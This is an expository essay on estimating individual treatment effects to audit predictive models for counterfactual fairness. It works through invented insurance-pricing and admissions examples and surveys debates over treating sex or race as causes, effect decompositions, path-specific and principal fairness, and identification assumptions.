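# Individual treatment effect estimation for counterfactual fairness in predictive models

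## Counterfactual fairness and the effect of an attribute on one person

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging a predictive model one person at a time. Suppose an insurer uses a model to price a woman's motor insurance. The model is counterfactually fair with respect to sex if her price would have been the same had she been a man, and if the same holds for every other customer had their sex been different. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic that should not unfairly affect a prediction. Here it is sex, with A = 1 for a woman and A = 0 for a man. Her features, X, are the other recorded facts that the model may use, such as her address and how far she drives.

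EU law bars insurers from using gender in their prices, and many no longer collect it. But this does not guarantee that gender has no effect on prices, because a postcode or an occupation can stand in for it, as Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025) point out in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*. They propose measuring counterfactual fairness as an individual treatment effect, the difference that the attribute makes to one person's predicted premium. The idea comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, and applying it to prices takes some technical work.

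### Potential outcomes and their averages

In a drug trial every patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), her result if she takes the drug, and Y(0), her result if she does not. The individual effect of the drug on patient i is the difference

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

We can never observe the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, illustrates this with a table in which one person took the treatment and has an outcome of 121, while another did not and has an outcome of 109. Each person's other outcome is unknown. Johansson, Shalit and Sontag (2016), in *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference*, observe that giving a patient one drug and later the other does not solve the problem, because the patient is no longer in the same state. Charpentier applies the framework to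 discrimination by using the protected attribute as the treatment, although no one can administer it and some dispute that sex or race can count as a treatment at all.

Researchers usually estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], across a whole population, but it can be a poor guide to the effect on any one person. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) gives the example of a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse. This problem is more serious for fairness, because an average effect of zero makes a model look fair. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, which introduced the standard, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) warn that a model could discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half and still have an average effect of zero.

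A narrower average is the conditional average effect, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], taken over people who share the features x. Many papers call estimates of this quantity "individual" effects. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE)*, objects to the name, using a simulated treatment whose effect on each person is 1 + x + z. The data contain x but not z. With a correlation of −1/3 between x and z and the spread that Vegetabile assumes for z, the conditional average effect is exactly 1 at every value of x. The treatment therefore appears to affect everyone equally, but its true effect is negative for more than a third of people. More data would not reveal the individual effects. Across 1,000 simulated data sets of 2,500 people each, an ordinary regression recovered the conditional average almost perfectly, but the individual effects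 remained widely scattered around it.

### Computing one person's counterfactual

Going from an average effect to the effect on one person requires assumptions about how that person's features came about. A structural causal model expresses these assumptions as equations, one for each observed variable. Each equation gives the variable as a function of its causes and of background variables, U, which are unobserved and which nothing else in the model affects. Together, the equations and the values of U determine the values of all the observed variables.

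A toy model with one feature is enough to show the calculation. Let X be the number of kilometres that a customer drives in town each month, and suppose that

X = 100A + U.

Being a woman adds 100 kilometres, and U stands for everything else that determines the distance, such as where she works. The numbers are invented. Our customer is a woman, A = 1, and her record shows X = 500. Her counterfactual takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, call abduction, action and prediction:

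1. Infer the background variables from the record. Since 500 = 100 × 1 + U, her U is 400.
2. Change the attribute. Set A = 0 and leave U at 400.
3. Recompute everything downstream of the attribute. Her distance becomes X = 100 × 0 + 400 = 400.

So 400 kilometres is her counterfactual feature, the value she would have had as a man. Suppose the insurer charges 200 euros plus half a euro per kilometre. Her factual prediction, the price for her as recorded, is 450 euros, and her counterfactual prediction is 400 euros. Her sex changes her price by 50 euros, although the pricing rule does not include sex.

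A hasty audit omits the third step. If the auditor only changed the entry for sex from "woman" to "man" and ran the model again, the distance would stay at 500 and the price at 450, and the auditor would report no effect. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) likewise points out that a loan applicant's gender also influences other entries in the record, so changing the gender entry alone does not show what the record would have been had the person's gender been different.

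Outside toy models, the first step seldom gives a single value for the background variable. In Kusner and colleagues' study of law school applicants, that variable is a student's knowledge, and grades and test scores only make some values of it more likely than others. The counterfactual prediction is therefore a probability distribution, which is why the formal definition is stated in terms of probabilities.

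### The formal definition

Write Ŷ for the prediction, and Ŷ(a) for the prediction that the three steps yield when step two sets the attribute to a. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every set of features x and every attribute value a,

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a) = y \mid A = a, X = x] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a') = y \mid A = a, X = x]$$

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. In words: use a person's actual record to work out what her background variables may be; then her prediction must have the same distribution whether the attribute stays as it is or changes. Both sides carry the same condition, X = x and A = a, because both concern the same person. Only the value in brackets after Ŷ differs.

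Charpentier writes the definition with X = x alone, leaving A out of the condition. In the toy model, a customer who drives 500 kilometres could then be either a woman with U = 400 or a man with U = 500. The two sides of the definition describe a mixture of both kinds of customer, so they can match even if individual predictions change, provided the changes offset each other. The same can happen with A included if the full record is consistent with several values of U. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model trained to remove an attribute's effects from predictions, therefore separates a unit-level version of the standard, which fixes U at one value u, from a population-level version, which compares whole distributions. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) also states the standard for a given u. For a prediction rule with no randomness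 of its own, the unit-level standard means that every individual effect on the prediction is zero.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule meets their definition if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or through other variables. In the toy model, the only such variable is U. The insurer does not observe U but can calculate it as X − 100A, and could charge 200 euros plus half a euro for each of these adjusted kilometres. Our customer would then pay 400 euros whether she were a woman or a man. This second rule has to use her sex to subtract its effect on her distance, but it meets the definition. The first rule does not, even though it never uses sex.

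The second rule also shows why a man who drives the same 500 kilometres cannot serve as her counterfactual. His U is 500, so the rule charges him 450 euros and her 400. Comparing them suggests that women get a 50-euro discount, but neither customer's price would change if their sex were different. Kusner and colleagues work through the general case in their supplement. If two people have the same features X but different attributes, their background variables must differ, so even a counterfactually fair predictor will usually give them different predictions.

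### Effect on the outcome and effect on the prediction

In a drug trial, Y is the patient's outcome. For an insurer, Y is the cost of a customer's future claims, and Ŷ is the model's forecast of that cost. Sex may affect Y, Ŷ or both. Counterfactual fairness concerns only the effect on Ŷ, which is what "individual effect" means from here on.

It is also the easier of the two to compute. To find the effect of sex on claims, a researcher would have to learn how claims arise and then estimate an outcome that never took place. Johansson and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to fit a function to the observed outcomes and use it to fill in the missing one. For the effect on the prediction no such fitting is necessary, because the insurer has the function already and can run it on any inputs. With f for the prediction rule and X(a) for the features that person i would have if the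 attribute were a, the individual effect is

$$\tau_i = f(X_i(1), 1) - f(X_i(0), 0).$$

For our customer, the first term is the price on her file. The second term is hard to estimate only because we don't know X(0), her counterfactual features. In the drug trial, the patient's features date from before the treatment, so the treatment doesn't change them. But a person's sex precedes nearly everything an insurer records about her, so it can affect those features.

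An attribute can affect either the outcome or the prediction without affecting the other. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that sets prices by car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Race therefore affects the price but not claims. If the insurer instead charged every customer the same price, an attribute would have no effect on the prediction, however strongly it influenced claims.

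There is some reason to confuse an attribute's effect on the score with its effect on the true outcome. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that, under suitable causal assumptions, the two are equal for the best possible score (the one with the smallest expected squared error). But real models are not the best possible, and many firms turn the score into a yes or a no, which can add a disparity of its own. If our insurer refused cover to anyone with a predicted cost above 425 euros, the 50-euro difference would determine whether a person got a policy.

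People disagree about whether an attribute should have no effect on the prediction when it does affect the outcome. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (Beigang, 2020) describes a transport department that predicts accident rates from driving ability before it issues licences. Severe visual impairment is a disability, and therefore a protected attribute, but it also reduces driving ability. The prediction therefore violates counterfactual fairness, yet hardly anyone would call it unfair. Beigang proposes requiring only that the attribute's effect on the prediction not exceed its effect on the outcome. By that test, our insurer's first rule would be acceptable if being a woman really did add 50 euros to expected claims through the extra driving in town.

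Kusner and colleagues have an answer to this in at least some cases. Suppose that people of one group default on loans more often because prejudiced employers refuse to hire them. The attribute then has a real effect on the outcome, but a bank that reproduces this effect in its decisions passes on the employers' prejudice. Fairness therefore depends largely on why the attribute affects the outcome, which cannot be determined from the size of either effect. Beigang's test is also harder to apply in practice, because it requires the effect on Y, which the auditor of a known prediction rule could otherwise do without. Beigang grants that in most of the striking cases of discrimination the attribute has no effect on the outcome, and in those cases the two criteria agree.

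### The order of subtraction

The individual effect is always the prediction under A = 1 minus the prediction under A = 0. Subtracting the factual prediction from the counterfactual one also works for one person, and it matches the question of what would change for this customer. It is unsuitable for a group because the factual prediction is the one under A = 1 for women and the one under A = 0 for men, so the same effect would have opposite signs for women and men.

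A second customer in the toy model is a man who drives 400 kilometres. His U is 400, so he would drive 500 kilometres if he were a woman. Under the insurer's first rule, the prices in euros are as follows.

| Customer | Factual prediction | Counterfactual prediction | Counterfactual minus factual | Individual effect (A = 1 minus A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 500 km | 450 | 400 | −50 | +50 |
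| Man, 400 km | 400 | 450 | +50 | +50 |

Being a woman adds 50 euros to the price in both rows, as the last column shows. The column before it averages to zero, so an auditor who relied on it and pooled the two customers would find no effect of sex. In a portfolio of such customers with 60% women, that column would average −10 euros, an average that depends as much on the share of women as on the pricing. Johansson and colleagues build the fixed order into their estimator, which takes factual minus counterfactual for people who received the treatment and counterfactual minus factual for people who did not.

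Which group gets the label 1 is arbitrary. Swapping the labels reverses every sign together, so it doesn't make any effects cancel, but readers need the labels alongside the number to know who pays more. Robertson and colleagues avoid the issue by taking the absolute difference between each person's two predictions. These differences cannot cancel either, but they don't show which group the model favours.

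## What it means to change a person's sex or race

To compute a counterfactual prediction, an auditor sets A = 0 for a customer whose record shows A = 1. In the toy model, this changes one number. For a real woman, it is less clear what would change. She might have been a man from birth or only from the day she applied for insurance, and she might or might not have chosen the same job. Each version gives different counterfactual features and a different effect, so the auditor has to define the change before estimating its effect.

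Suppose Anna Novak applies for an engineering job, and her application lists a degree, ten years of work and a two-year break to look after a child. A researcher sends the employer a second copy, identical except that the name at the top is Adam Novak. The employer invites Adam to an interview and rejects Anna. Even if nothing but the name can explain this, it is debatable whether the researcher has found an effect of Anna's sex.

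### Sex as a treatment

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, limits causes to things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment. The experiment may be too expensive or unethical to run, but it must make sense to expose the same person to either treatment. Coaching for an exam can be a cause, since the same student could have gone without it. In Holland's view, being a woman cannot be a cause, because changing an attribute changes the person, who is then no longer the same unit of study. The statement "She did well on the exam because she is a woman" then means only that women did better than men. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, recalls that Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin made up the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this position.

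By this standard the name on an application can be a cause, because anyone can change it. But changing the name only changes what the employer reads, and nothing about Anna. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the name on the employer's decision, not the effect of sex on Anna's prospects, which is undefined on Holland's account. The 50 euros that sex adds to our customer's price in the toy model would also be undefined, which is a more serious problem than being hard to estimate.

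In the United States, various rules forbid action taken "because of" or "on account of" a person's race or sex. Greiner (2007), in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*, notes that this wording suggests a causal inquiry. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose conducting such an inquiry by replacing the actual trait with someone's perception of it, which an experimenter can change. In the Novak experiment, for example, the treatment is the employer's belief about the applicant's sex.

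Defining the treatment as perceived sex also makes clear when it occurs. The employer forms a belief about Anna's sex on reading her name, after her degree, work history and career break, so a researcher can hold those fixed. If the treatment were sex itself, which came before them, holding them fixed would remove part of the effect under study, an error statisticians call post-treatment bias. Greiner and Rubin use studies of race in death penalty decisions to show why timing matters.

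In a predictive model, the closest equivalent of changing perceived sex is to change only the input that records or reveals it, such as an entry for sex or a name. The effect on the prediction is then f(X, 1) − f(X, 0), with the recorded features X the same in both terms. This is the hasty audit from the toy model. Defining the treatment as perceived sex makes the effect clear and easy to compute, but it leaves out any earlier effect of sex on the features. In the Novak case, the researcher would not learn whether Adam would have taken the two-year break.

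Kusner and colleagues treat sex and race themselves as causes, and consider it counterproductive to claim that they cannot be. They read "set A to a different value" as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible alone, although nobody could carry out all of them together. One is randomising the names on job applications, which changes how an employer perceives an applicant's race. For Anna, the others might include changing the advice she got from teachers and the decision about which parent would stay at home. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) similarly treats race as a bundle of elements that researchers can study separately, for instance by measuring the effect of exposure to a racial cue.

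On this reading, the Novak experiment measures part of the effect of Anna's sex. But the shorthand is only as definite as the list of interventions behind it. Kusner and colleagues place the intervention "at a particular time", and the choice of time matters. The 100 extra kilometres in the toy model might result from a lifetime as a woman. A change of sex on the day Anna applied for insurance would leave her job and home unchanged, and probably her distance too. An auditor who writes X = 100A + U has therefore assumed a time for the intervention, even if the audit report doesn't state it.

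### Categories that consist of their supposed effects

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* observes that it is doubtful whether even an imaginary manipulation could change a person's race and nothing else about her. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) attribute this difficulty to the nature of social categories and think that a better experiment would not remove it.

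They argue against modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram is a separate mechanism that could be altered without disturbing the others. In their example, a diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Mass on Sunday. If modularity held, every Catholic could go to temple on Saturday instead, and "Catholic" would still mean what it means today and have all its other effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so the relation between them is constitutive, like that between water and its atoms. A water molecule that loses a hydrogen nucleus becomes a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

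Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the same is true of sex. More men than women apply to mathematics departments, and people associate mathematics with men. Causal diagrams present such facts as effects of a bodily trait, but in their view these facts are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in this society.

They support this with the example of attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants because they have attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in social life depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes grew up hearing that mathematics was not for them, rejecting them would become discrimination, because the category would then mean more than the physical trait. The facts that a causal diagram lists as effects of sex are therefore the reason for protecting sex.

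Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the criticism to the usual interpretation of experiments like the one with the Novaks. An employer who reads "Adam" may also interpret the rest of the application differently, because a two-year break to look after a child means something different for a man than for a woman. The experiment still shows that the employer treated two identical records differently, but it cannot isolate an effect of sex alone, because in their view no such effect exists. Their later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), addresses the approach based on perception.

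An auditor can compute the difference between two prices whatever sex turns out to be, because the pricing rule is a function that returns a definite price for any record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that a feature can differ for one individual while the category stays the same, as with a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility. But their argument threatens the structural equation that supplies the second record, because the equation treats "woman" and "drives 100 kilometres more" as separable. They propose drawing diagrams of what constitutes a category, as a basis for debating how to treat its members fairly. Such diagrams yield no counterfactual features, so an auditor who wants a number has to adopt one of the other definitions of the treatment and state which.

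### Total, direct, indirect and spurious effects

An auditor must also decide which effects of the attribute to count. The model may use the entry for sex directly, and sex may also change a mediator, a feature such as distance that in turn affects the prediction. These two routes can be separated using Ŷ(a, M(a′)), the prediction when the model receives the attribute value a but the mediators M have the values they would have had under a′. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calls this a nested counterfactual. If a and a′ are the same, it is the ordinary prediction Ŷ(a).

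Suppose our insurer starts charging everyone 200 euros, plus 0.50 euros per kilometre for men or 0.60 euros for women. Our customer drives 500 kilometres and would drive 400 as a man, so the two rates and two distances give four possible prices.

| | 400 km, her distance as a man | 500 km, her distance as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for men | 400 | 450 |
| Rate for women | 440 | 500 |

The total effect is the individual effect from the previous section, 500 − 400 = 100 euros. It splits into a direct and an indirect effect:

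$$\underbrace{\hat{Y}(1,M(1)) - \hat{Y}(0,M(0))}_{\text{total: }100} = \underbrace{\hat{Y}(1,M(0)) - \hat{Y}(0,M(0))}_{\text{direct: }40} + \underbrace{\hat{Y}(1,M(1)) - \hat{Y}(1,M(0))}_{\text{indirect: }60}$$

The direct effect comes from changing the rate while keeping the distance at 400 kilometres. The indirect effect comes from then changing the distance while keeping the rate for women. Averaging these effects over a population gives the natural direct and natural indirect effects.

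This split depends on the order of the two changes. If the distance changes before the rate, the direct and indirect effects are 50 euros each. Both splits add up to 100 euros, and neither is more correct. Mahajan (2025), in *CausalFairnessInAction*, uses symmetric versions that average the two orders, which here would give a direct effect of 45 euros and an indirect effect of 55.

There is also a controlled direct effect, which sets the mediator to one chosen value m for everybody:

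$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[\hat{Y}(1,m) - \hat{Y}(0,m)].$$

This direct effect is 40 euros at 400 kilometres and 100 euros at 1,000 kilometres. It has no matching indirect effect, so it cannot be part of a sum like the one above. *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization* (Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou, 2020) points out that its size also depends on which mediators the analyst includes. If women and men differ in how much they drive at night, and a model's inputs include sex but not night driving, the model can use sex as a proxy for night driving. The resulting price difference will look like a direct effect of sex.

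Two groups can also receive different predictions for reasons that the attribute did not cause. A confounder, such as birthplace in the case of race, may be related to the attribute and also affect the features. The difference that results is the spurious effect. Its place in the overall gap between the groups follows from adding and subtracting one term:

$$E[\hat{Y} \mid A=1] - E[\hat{Y} \mid A=0] = \underbrace{E[\hat{Y}(1) - \hat{Y}(0) \mid A=1]}_{\text{average total effect when } A=1} + \underbrace{E[\hat{Y}(0) \mid A=1] - E[\hat{Y}(0) \mid A=0]}_{\text{spurious effect}}$$

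The spurious effect is the gap between groups that would remain if everyone had A = 0. Individual effects don't include it, because a person's confounders keep their values when the attribute changes. Two groups can therefore differ widely even if every individual effect is zero.

Mahajan decomposes the racial gap in predictions from a model fitted to the COMPAS data, records of US criminal defendants that researchers often use to study fairness. The model was 32.6 percentage points more likely to predict a high risk of reoffending for Black people than for white people.

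| Part of the gap | Route | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Race as an input to the model | 15.4 |
| Indirect effect | Mediators such as prior offences | 7.1 |
| Spurious effect | Age and gender | 10.1 |
| Total gap | | 32.6 |

On these figures, nearly a third of the gap is not an effect of race. But that conclusion depends on the causal diagram, which the analyst could not determine from the data alone. This diagram treats age and gender as confounders, though neither causes a person's race. If the police tend to arrest Black people at younger ages, age at arrest is a mediator, and its share of the 10.1 points belongs to the indirect effect.

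### Berkeley and the choice of acceptable paths

The standard example of a disputed path comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 it admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, and some admitted women at slightly higher rates than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

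An example with two invented departments reproduces the overall figures. One department admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, and neither takes sex into account. If 60% of men apply to the easier department, the university admits 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44% of them. If 37.5% of women apply to it, the university admits 35% of them. Sex has no direct effect on admission, and the whole gap of nine percentage points comes from the choice of department.

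The original form of counterfactual fairness counts this path like any other. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in this example and without confounding, a counterfactually fair process must admit men and women at the same overall rate. The invented university's process would therefore fail the standard even though each department ignores sex, because some women would have applied to the easier department had they been men.

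Kusner and colleagues discuss the case in their supplement and judge the path acceptable if the applicant controls the choice of department. They add that if sex affects admission only through that choice, one could say that sex is not a protected attribute here. The definition cannot settle whether it is one. Deciding what counts as a protected attribute is a value judgement that nobody should leave to an automated procedure, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

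Sex might also affect admission directly, because of prejudice. For this situation Kusner and colleagues propose a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness. The analyst first lists the unfair paths from the attribute to the outcome. Let F be the features that lie on none of them, and x_F their recorded values. The prediction is fair if

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a, x_F) = y \mid A=a, X=x] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a', x_F) = y \mid A=a, X=x]$$

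for every prediction y and every other attribute value a′. The three steps from the toy model still apply, with one change. After inferring the background variables and changing the attribute, the analyst leaves the features in F as recorded and recomputes only the others. At Berkeley, F contains the choice of department. A woman who applied to study English is compared with herself as a man who also applied to study English. If F is empty, the definition reduces to the original one.

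The judgement about paths can change the result of an audit. If our insurer considers distance a fair reason to charge more, the auditor keeps our customer's distance at 500 kilometres and changes only her sex. The effect is then 500 − 450 = 50 euros with separate rates for women and men, and zero with the original single rate of half a euro per kilometre. Changing only her sex was a hasty audit under the original standard, but it is the right calculation for someone who considers every mediator acceptable. For a known pricing rule, this calculation also gives the same-features contrast, the average difference in prediction between people with A = 1 and people with A = 0 who have the same recorded features.

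The law offers some guidance on which effects of a protected attribute to rule out. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, relate this choice to two legal doctrines in the US and the EU. Disparate treatment concerns the use of the attribute itself, and they express its absence as a direct effect of zero, the minimum that fairness requires. Disparate impact concerns neutral practices that harm a protected group, and in its extreme form the doctrine would rule out every effect of the attribute. Business necessity falls between the two and allows a firm to use a feature related to the attribute if its business requires it.

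Di Stefano and colleagues require only that a model not learn the controlled direct effect. They consider a feature fair if it is relevant to the problem, does not itself measure a protected attribute, and was not measured before the attribute. In a financial application where race is the protected attribute, they would normally accept income as a feature and reject the race of the applicant's mother. Kusner and colleagues are more concerned with mediators that result from unfair treatment, such as income when prejudiced employers underpay one group.

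The same concern applies to the choice of department at Berkeley. Plecko and Bareinboim allow that society may have given women the wrong incentives, but distinguish this from discrimination by the university. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the separation of paths. If the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means, setting it aside leaves no direct effect of sex. The complaint is also about a world where women and men apply to mathematics at different rates, and they doubt that it helps to know how the university would treat women if those rates were equal. This is a serious objection to treating the direct effect as a complete measure of discrimination. It is less damaging to the narrower finding that the invented departments admitted women and men at the same rate, because that holds under any theory of what sex is.

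### Principal counterfactual fairness

Path-specific fairness separates acceptable from unacceptable routes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness on Principal Stratum*, instead separate the people for whom the attribute matters to the real outcome from those for whom it does not. Their example is a leg disability. A college should not treat applicants differently because of one, but a coach who selects runners may reasonably consider it. Their criterion, principal counterfactual fairness, requires equal predictions only for people whose attribute has no individual effect on the outcome:

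$$\text{if } Y_i(1) = Y_i(0), \text{ then } \hat{Y}_i(1) = \hat{Y}_i(0).$$

Principal counterfactual fairness takes its name from principal stratification, a method that groups people by their pair of potential outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a customer makes a claim this year, there are four groups: those who would claim as either sex, those who would claim as neither, those who would claim only as a woman and those who would claim only as a man. The criterion requires that sex have no effect on the prediction for the first two groups and sets no limit for the other two. Beigang's test limits the effect on the prediction to the size of the effect on the outcome, so it also requires zero effect for the first two groups, but it limits the effect for the other two as well.

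The criterion has the uncomfortable consequence that a bank may hold a borrower's race against him if he defaults only because prejudiced employers refused to hire him on account of his race. He loses protection because race has an individual effect on his outcome, while a borrower unaffected by the prejudice keeps full protection. The criterion suits the runners better than the borrowers, because a leg disability affects running speed without anyone's prejudice.

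In practice, an auditor also cannot tell who belongs to the protected groups, because that requires both potential outcomes of the same person, and only one of them ever occurs. Suppose 30% of customers would claim if all were women, and 20% if all were men. At one extreme, everyone who would claim as a man would also claim as a woman, so sex changes the outcome for only 10% of customers and 90% are unaffected. At the other extreme, no one would claim as both, so sex changes the outcome for 30% + 20% = 50% and the other 50% are unaffected. Both cases produce the same two claim rates, so data on those rates cannot distinguish them.

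Principal fairness is a related criterion that groups people by how a decision would affect their outcome. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) proves that it generally cannot be evaluated, even with unlimited data, because the data do not determine the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes.

An additional assumption can narrow the range. The usual one, as *Semiparametric principal stratification analysis beyond monotonicity* (2025) explains, is monotonicity, which rules out effects in one of the two directions. If being a woman never prevents a claim, the unaffected share is 90%. Alternatively, one can assume that the two potential outcomes are independent among people with the same measured characteristics. If all the customers in the example are alike in those characteristics, 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% would claim as either sex and 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% as neither, so the unaffected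 share is 62%. The difference between 90% and 62% comes entirely from the assumption. Li and colleagues derive statistical bounds for checking whether an algorithm meets their criterion, and propose a way to correct its decisions while changing as few as possible.

Under monotonicity, 20 of every 30 women who claim would also have claimed as men, but even if that share is right, nothing in their records identifies the 20. The insurer has even less information, because it sets the price before anyone has claimed. If it cannot rule out that a given customer is unaffected, it can be sure of meeting the criterion only by giving her the same price under either sex. When this is true of every customer, the requirement is the same as ordinary counterfactual fairness.

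## The assumptions needed to estimate the effect

After deciding what it means to change a person's sex or race, an auditor must work out which features the person would then have had. In the toy model, the equation X = 100A + U gave the answer. A real auditor has only a table of customers, which cannot show how far any of the women would have driven as men, so the auditor has to make assumptions. Four assumptions are enough to estimate the average effect of the attribute on the prediction. Estimating the effect on one person requires a further assumption, which no data can confirm.

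### The causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly affect the second. Plecko and Bareinboim point out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. An arrow from sex to distance allows a direct effect of any size, including zero, while omitting the arrow assumes there is no direct effect. The auditor uses the graph to decide which features to recompute when the attribute changes. If an arrow is wrongly omitted, a feature that should have changed keeps its recorded value.

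Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs, according to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, so it is hard to defend one complete graph. Plecko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model requires less detail. It groups the variables into the protected attribute, the confounders (Z), the mediators (M) and the outcome, and the auditor doesn't need to know how the mediators affect one another. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) adopt the same model in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*. They suggest treating features whose group is unclear as mediators, but only as a heuristic.

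Many papers use a simpler model, in which nothing causes the protected attribute A. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, write that they know of no causal model in this literature with an arrow pointing to A. In such a model, the background variables are independent of A, so any difference between the groups' features is an effect of A. The standard fairness model instead allows A to be correlated with the confounders, as race is with birthplace. Ma and colleagues stress that this is the weaker assumption, because leaving out the link means assuming there is none.

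The choice of causal model can change the whole result, even when the customer data are the same. Suppose that the insurer's female customers drive an average of 550 kilometres a month in town and its male customers 450. Customers who live in the city drive 600 kilometres and those in the country 400, whatever their sex, and three quarters of the women but only a quarter of the men live in the city. In the simpler model, sex adds 100 kilometres to the distance and therefore 50 euros to the price. If the auditor treats place of residence as a confounder, sex adds nothing, because women and men in the same place drive equally far. But if women are more likely to live in the city because they are women, residence is a mediator and the 50 euros are a real effect of sex.

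### Consistency, overlap and hidden common causes

The second assumption is consistency, which means that if a person's attribute is a, her recorded mediators are the ones she has under a. In symbols, if A = a, then M = M(a). The auditor can therefore read a woman's distance under A = 1 directly from her record.

Consistency fails if the record is wrong, and it becomes doubtful if one value of A covers several conditions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, for example, codes race in the COMPAS data as African-American or other. "Other" includes both white and Hispanic defendants, so setting A to "other" does not specify which group a Black defendant would have belonged to. The paper warns that comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else would have given entirely different results.

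Overlap requires both values of the attribute to occur among people with the same confounders:

$$0 < \Pr(A = 1 \mid Z = z) < 1 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ that occurs.}$$

If all the insurer's city customers were women, the insurer would have no evidence of how far men drive there and could only extrapolate from its rural customers. Having very few men in the city would also cause trouble. One standard estimator weights each person by the inverse of the probability of their attribute value given the confounders. If men made up 1% of city customers, each would get a weight of 100, and one unusual man could shift the result. An auditor can at least check the data for such gaps.

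That is not possible for the fourth assumption, which rules out unmeasured common causes of the attribute and the mediators. Formally, M(a) is independent of A given Z. Among customers who live in the same place, the women, had they been men, would then have driven as far as the men do, so the auditor can use the men's records in place of the missing ones. If the insurer has not recorded where people live, the assumption fails and the auditor attributes the effect of residence to sex.

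The assumption may not be safe even for sex, which hardly anything causes, because the way people enter a data set can create a correlation without any common cause. In the example, the insurer may have advertised to women in the city and to men in the country. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that under this kind of selection, which depends only on the attribute and the confounders, the usual formulas for the direct, indirect and spurious effects still give the same numbers. Only the interpretation changes, because the spurious part now reflects who entered the data.

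Selection that depends on a mediator is a more serious problem. Suppose that half of all women and half of all men in the city drive 400 kilometres and the rest drive 600, so sex has no effect on distance. The insurer accepts every woman but turns away two out of three men who drive 600. Three quarters of its male customers then drive 400 kilometres, and the men's average is 450, against 500 for the women. An auditor with only the customer table would conclude that being a woman adds 50 kilometres, or 25 euros. Comparing people in the same place doesn't help, because the insurer selected its male customers by distance. The COMPAS data carry a similar risk, since they contain only people the police arrested.

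### Why an average needs less

With these four assumptions, the auditor can calculate the average prediction that would result if everyone had the attribute value a:

$$E[\hat{Y}(a)] = \sum_z \Pr(Z = z)\, E[\hat{Y} \mid A = a, Z = z].$$

The customer table contains everything on the right-hand side. The auditor averages the women's prices in each place of residence, weights these averages by each place's share of all customers, does the same for the men, and subtracts one result from the other. The calculation doesn't require knowing what a particular woman would have paid as a man.

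Estimating the effect on one person requires knowing that person's counterfactual outcome. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, note that even a randomised experiment generally cannot determine this outcome. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) lists the need for individual counterfactuals as an extra difficulty of counterfactual fairness compared with average effects.

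Two structural equations for the toy model show the problem. Suppose there is no confounding, and let V be a background variable that follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 100 kilometres. The two candidates are

$$X = 450 + 100A + V \qquad \text{and} \qquad X = 450 + 100A + (1 - 2A)V.$$

For men, both equations reduce to 450 + V. For women, the first gives 550 + V and the second 550 − V. Because V and −V have the same distribution, so do the data from the two equations. This would be true even in an experiment that could assign people their sex.

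Yet the equations give different results for our customer, the woman who drives 500 kilometres. Under the first, her V is −50 and she would drive 400 kilometres as a man, as before. Under the second, her V is 50 and she would still drive 500. At half a euro per kilometre, her sex adds 50 euros to her price under the first equation and nothing under the second, although the average effect over all customers is 50 euros under both.

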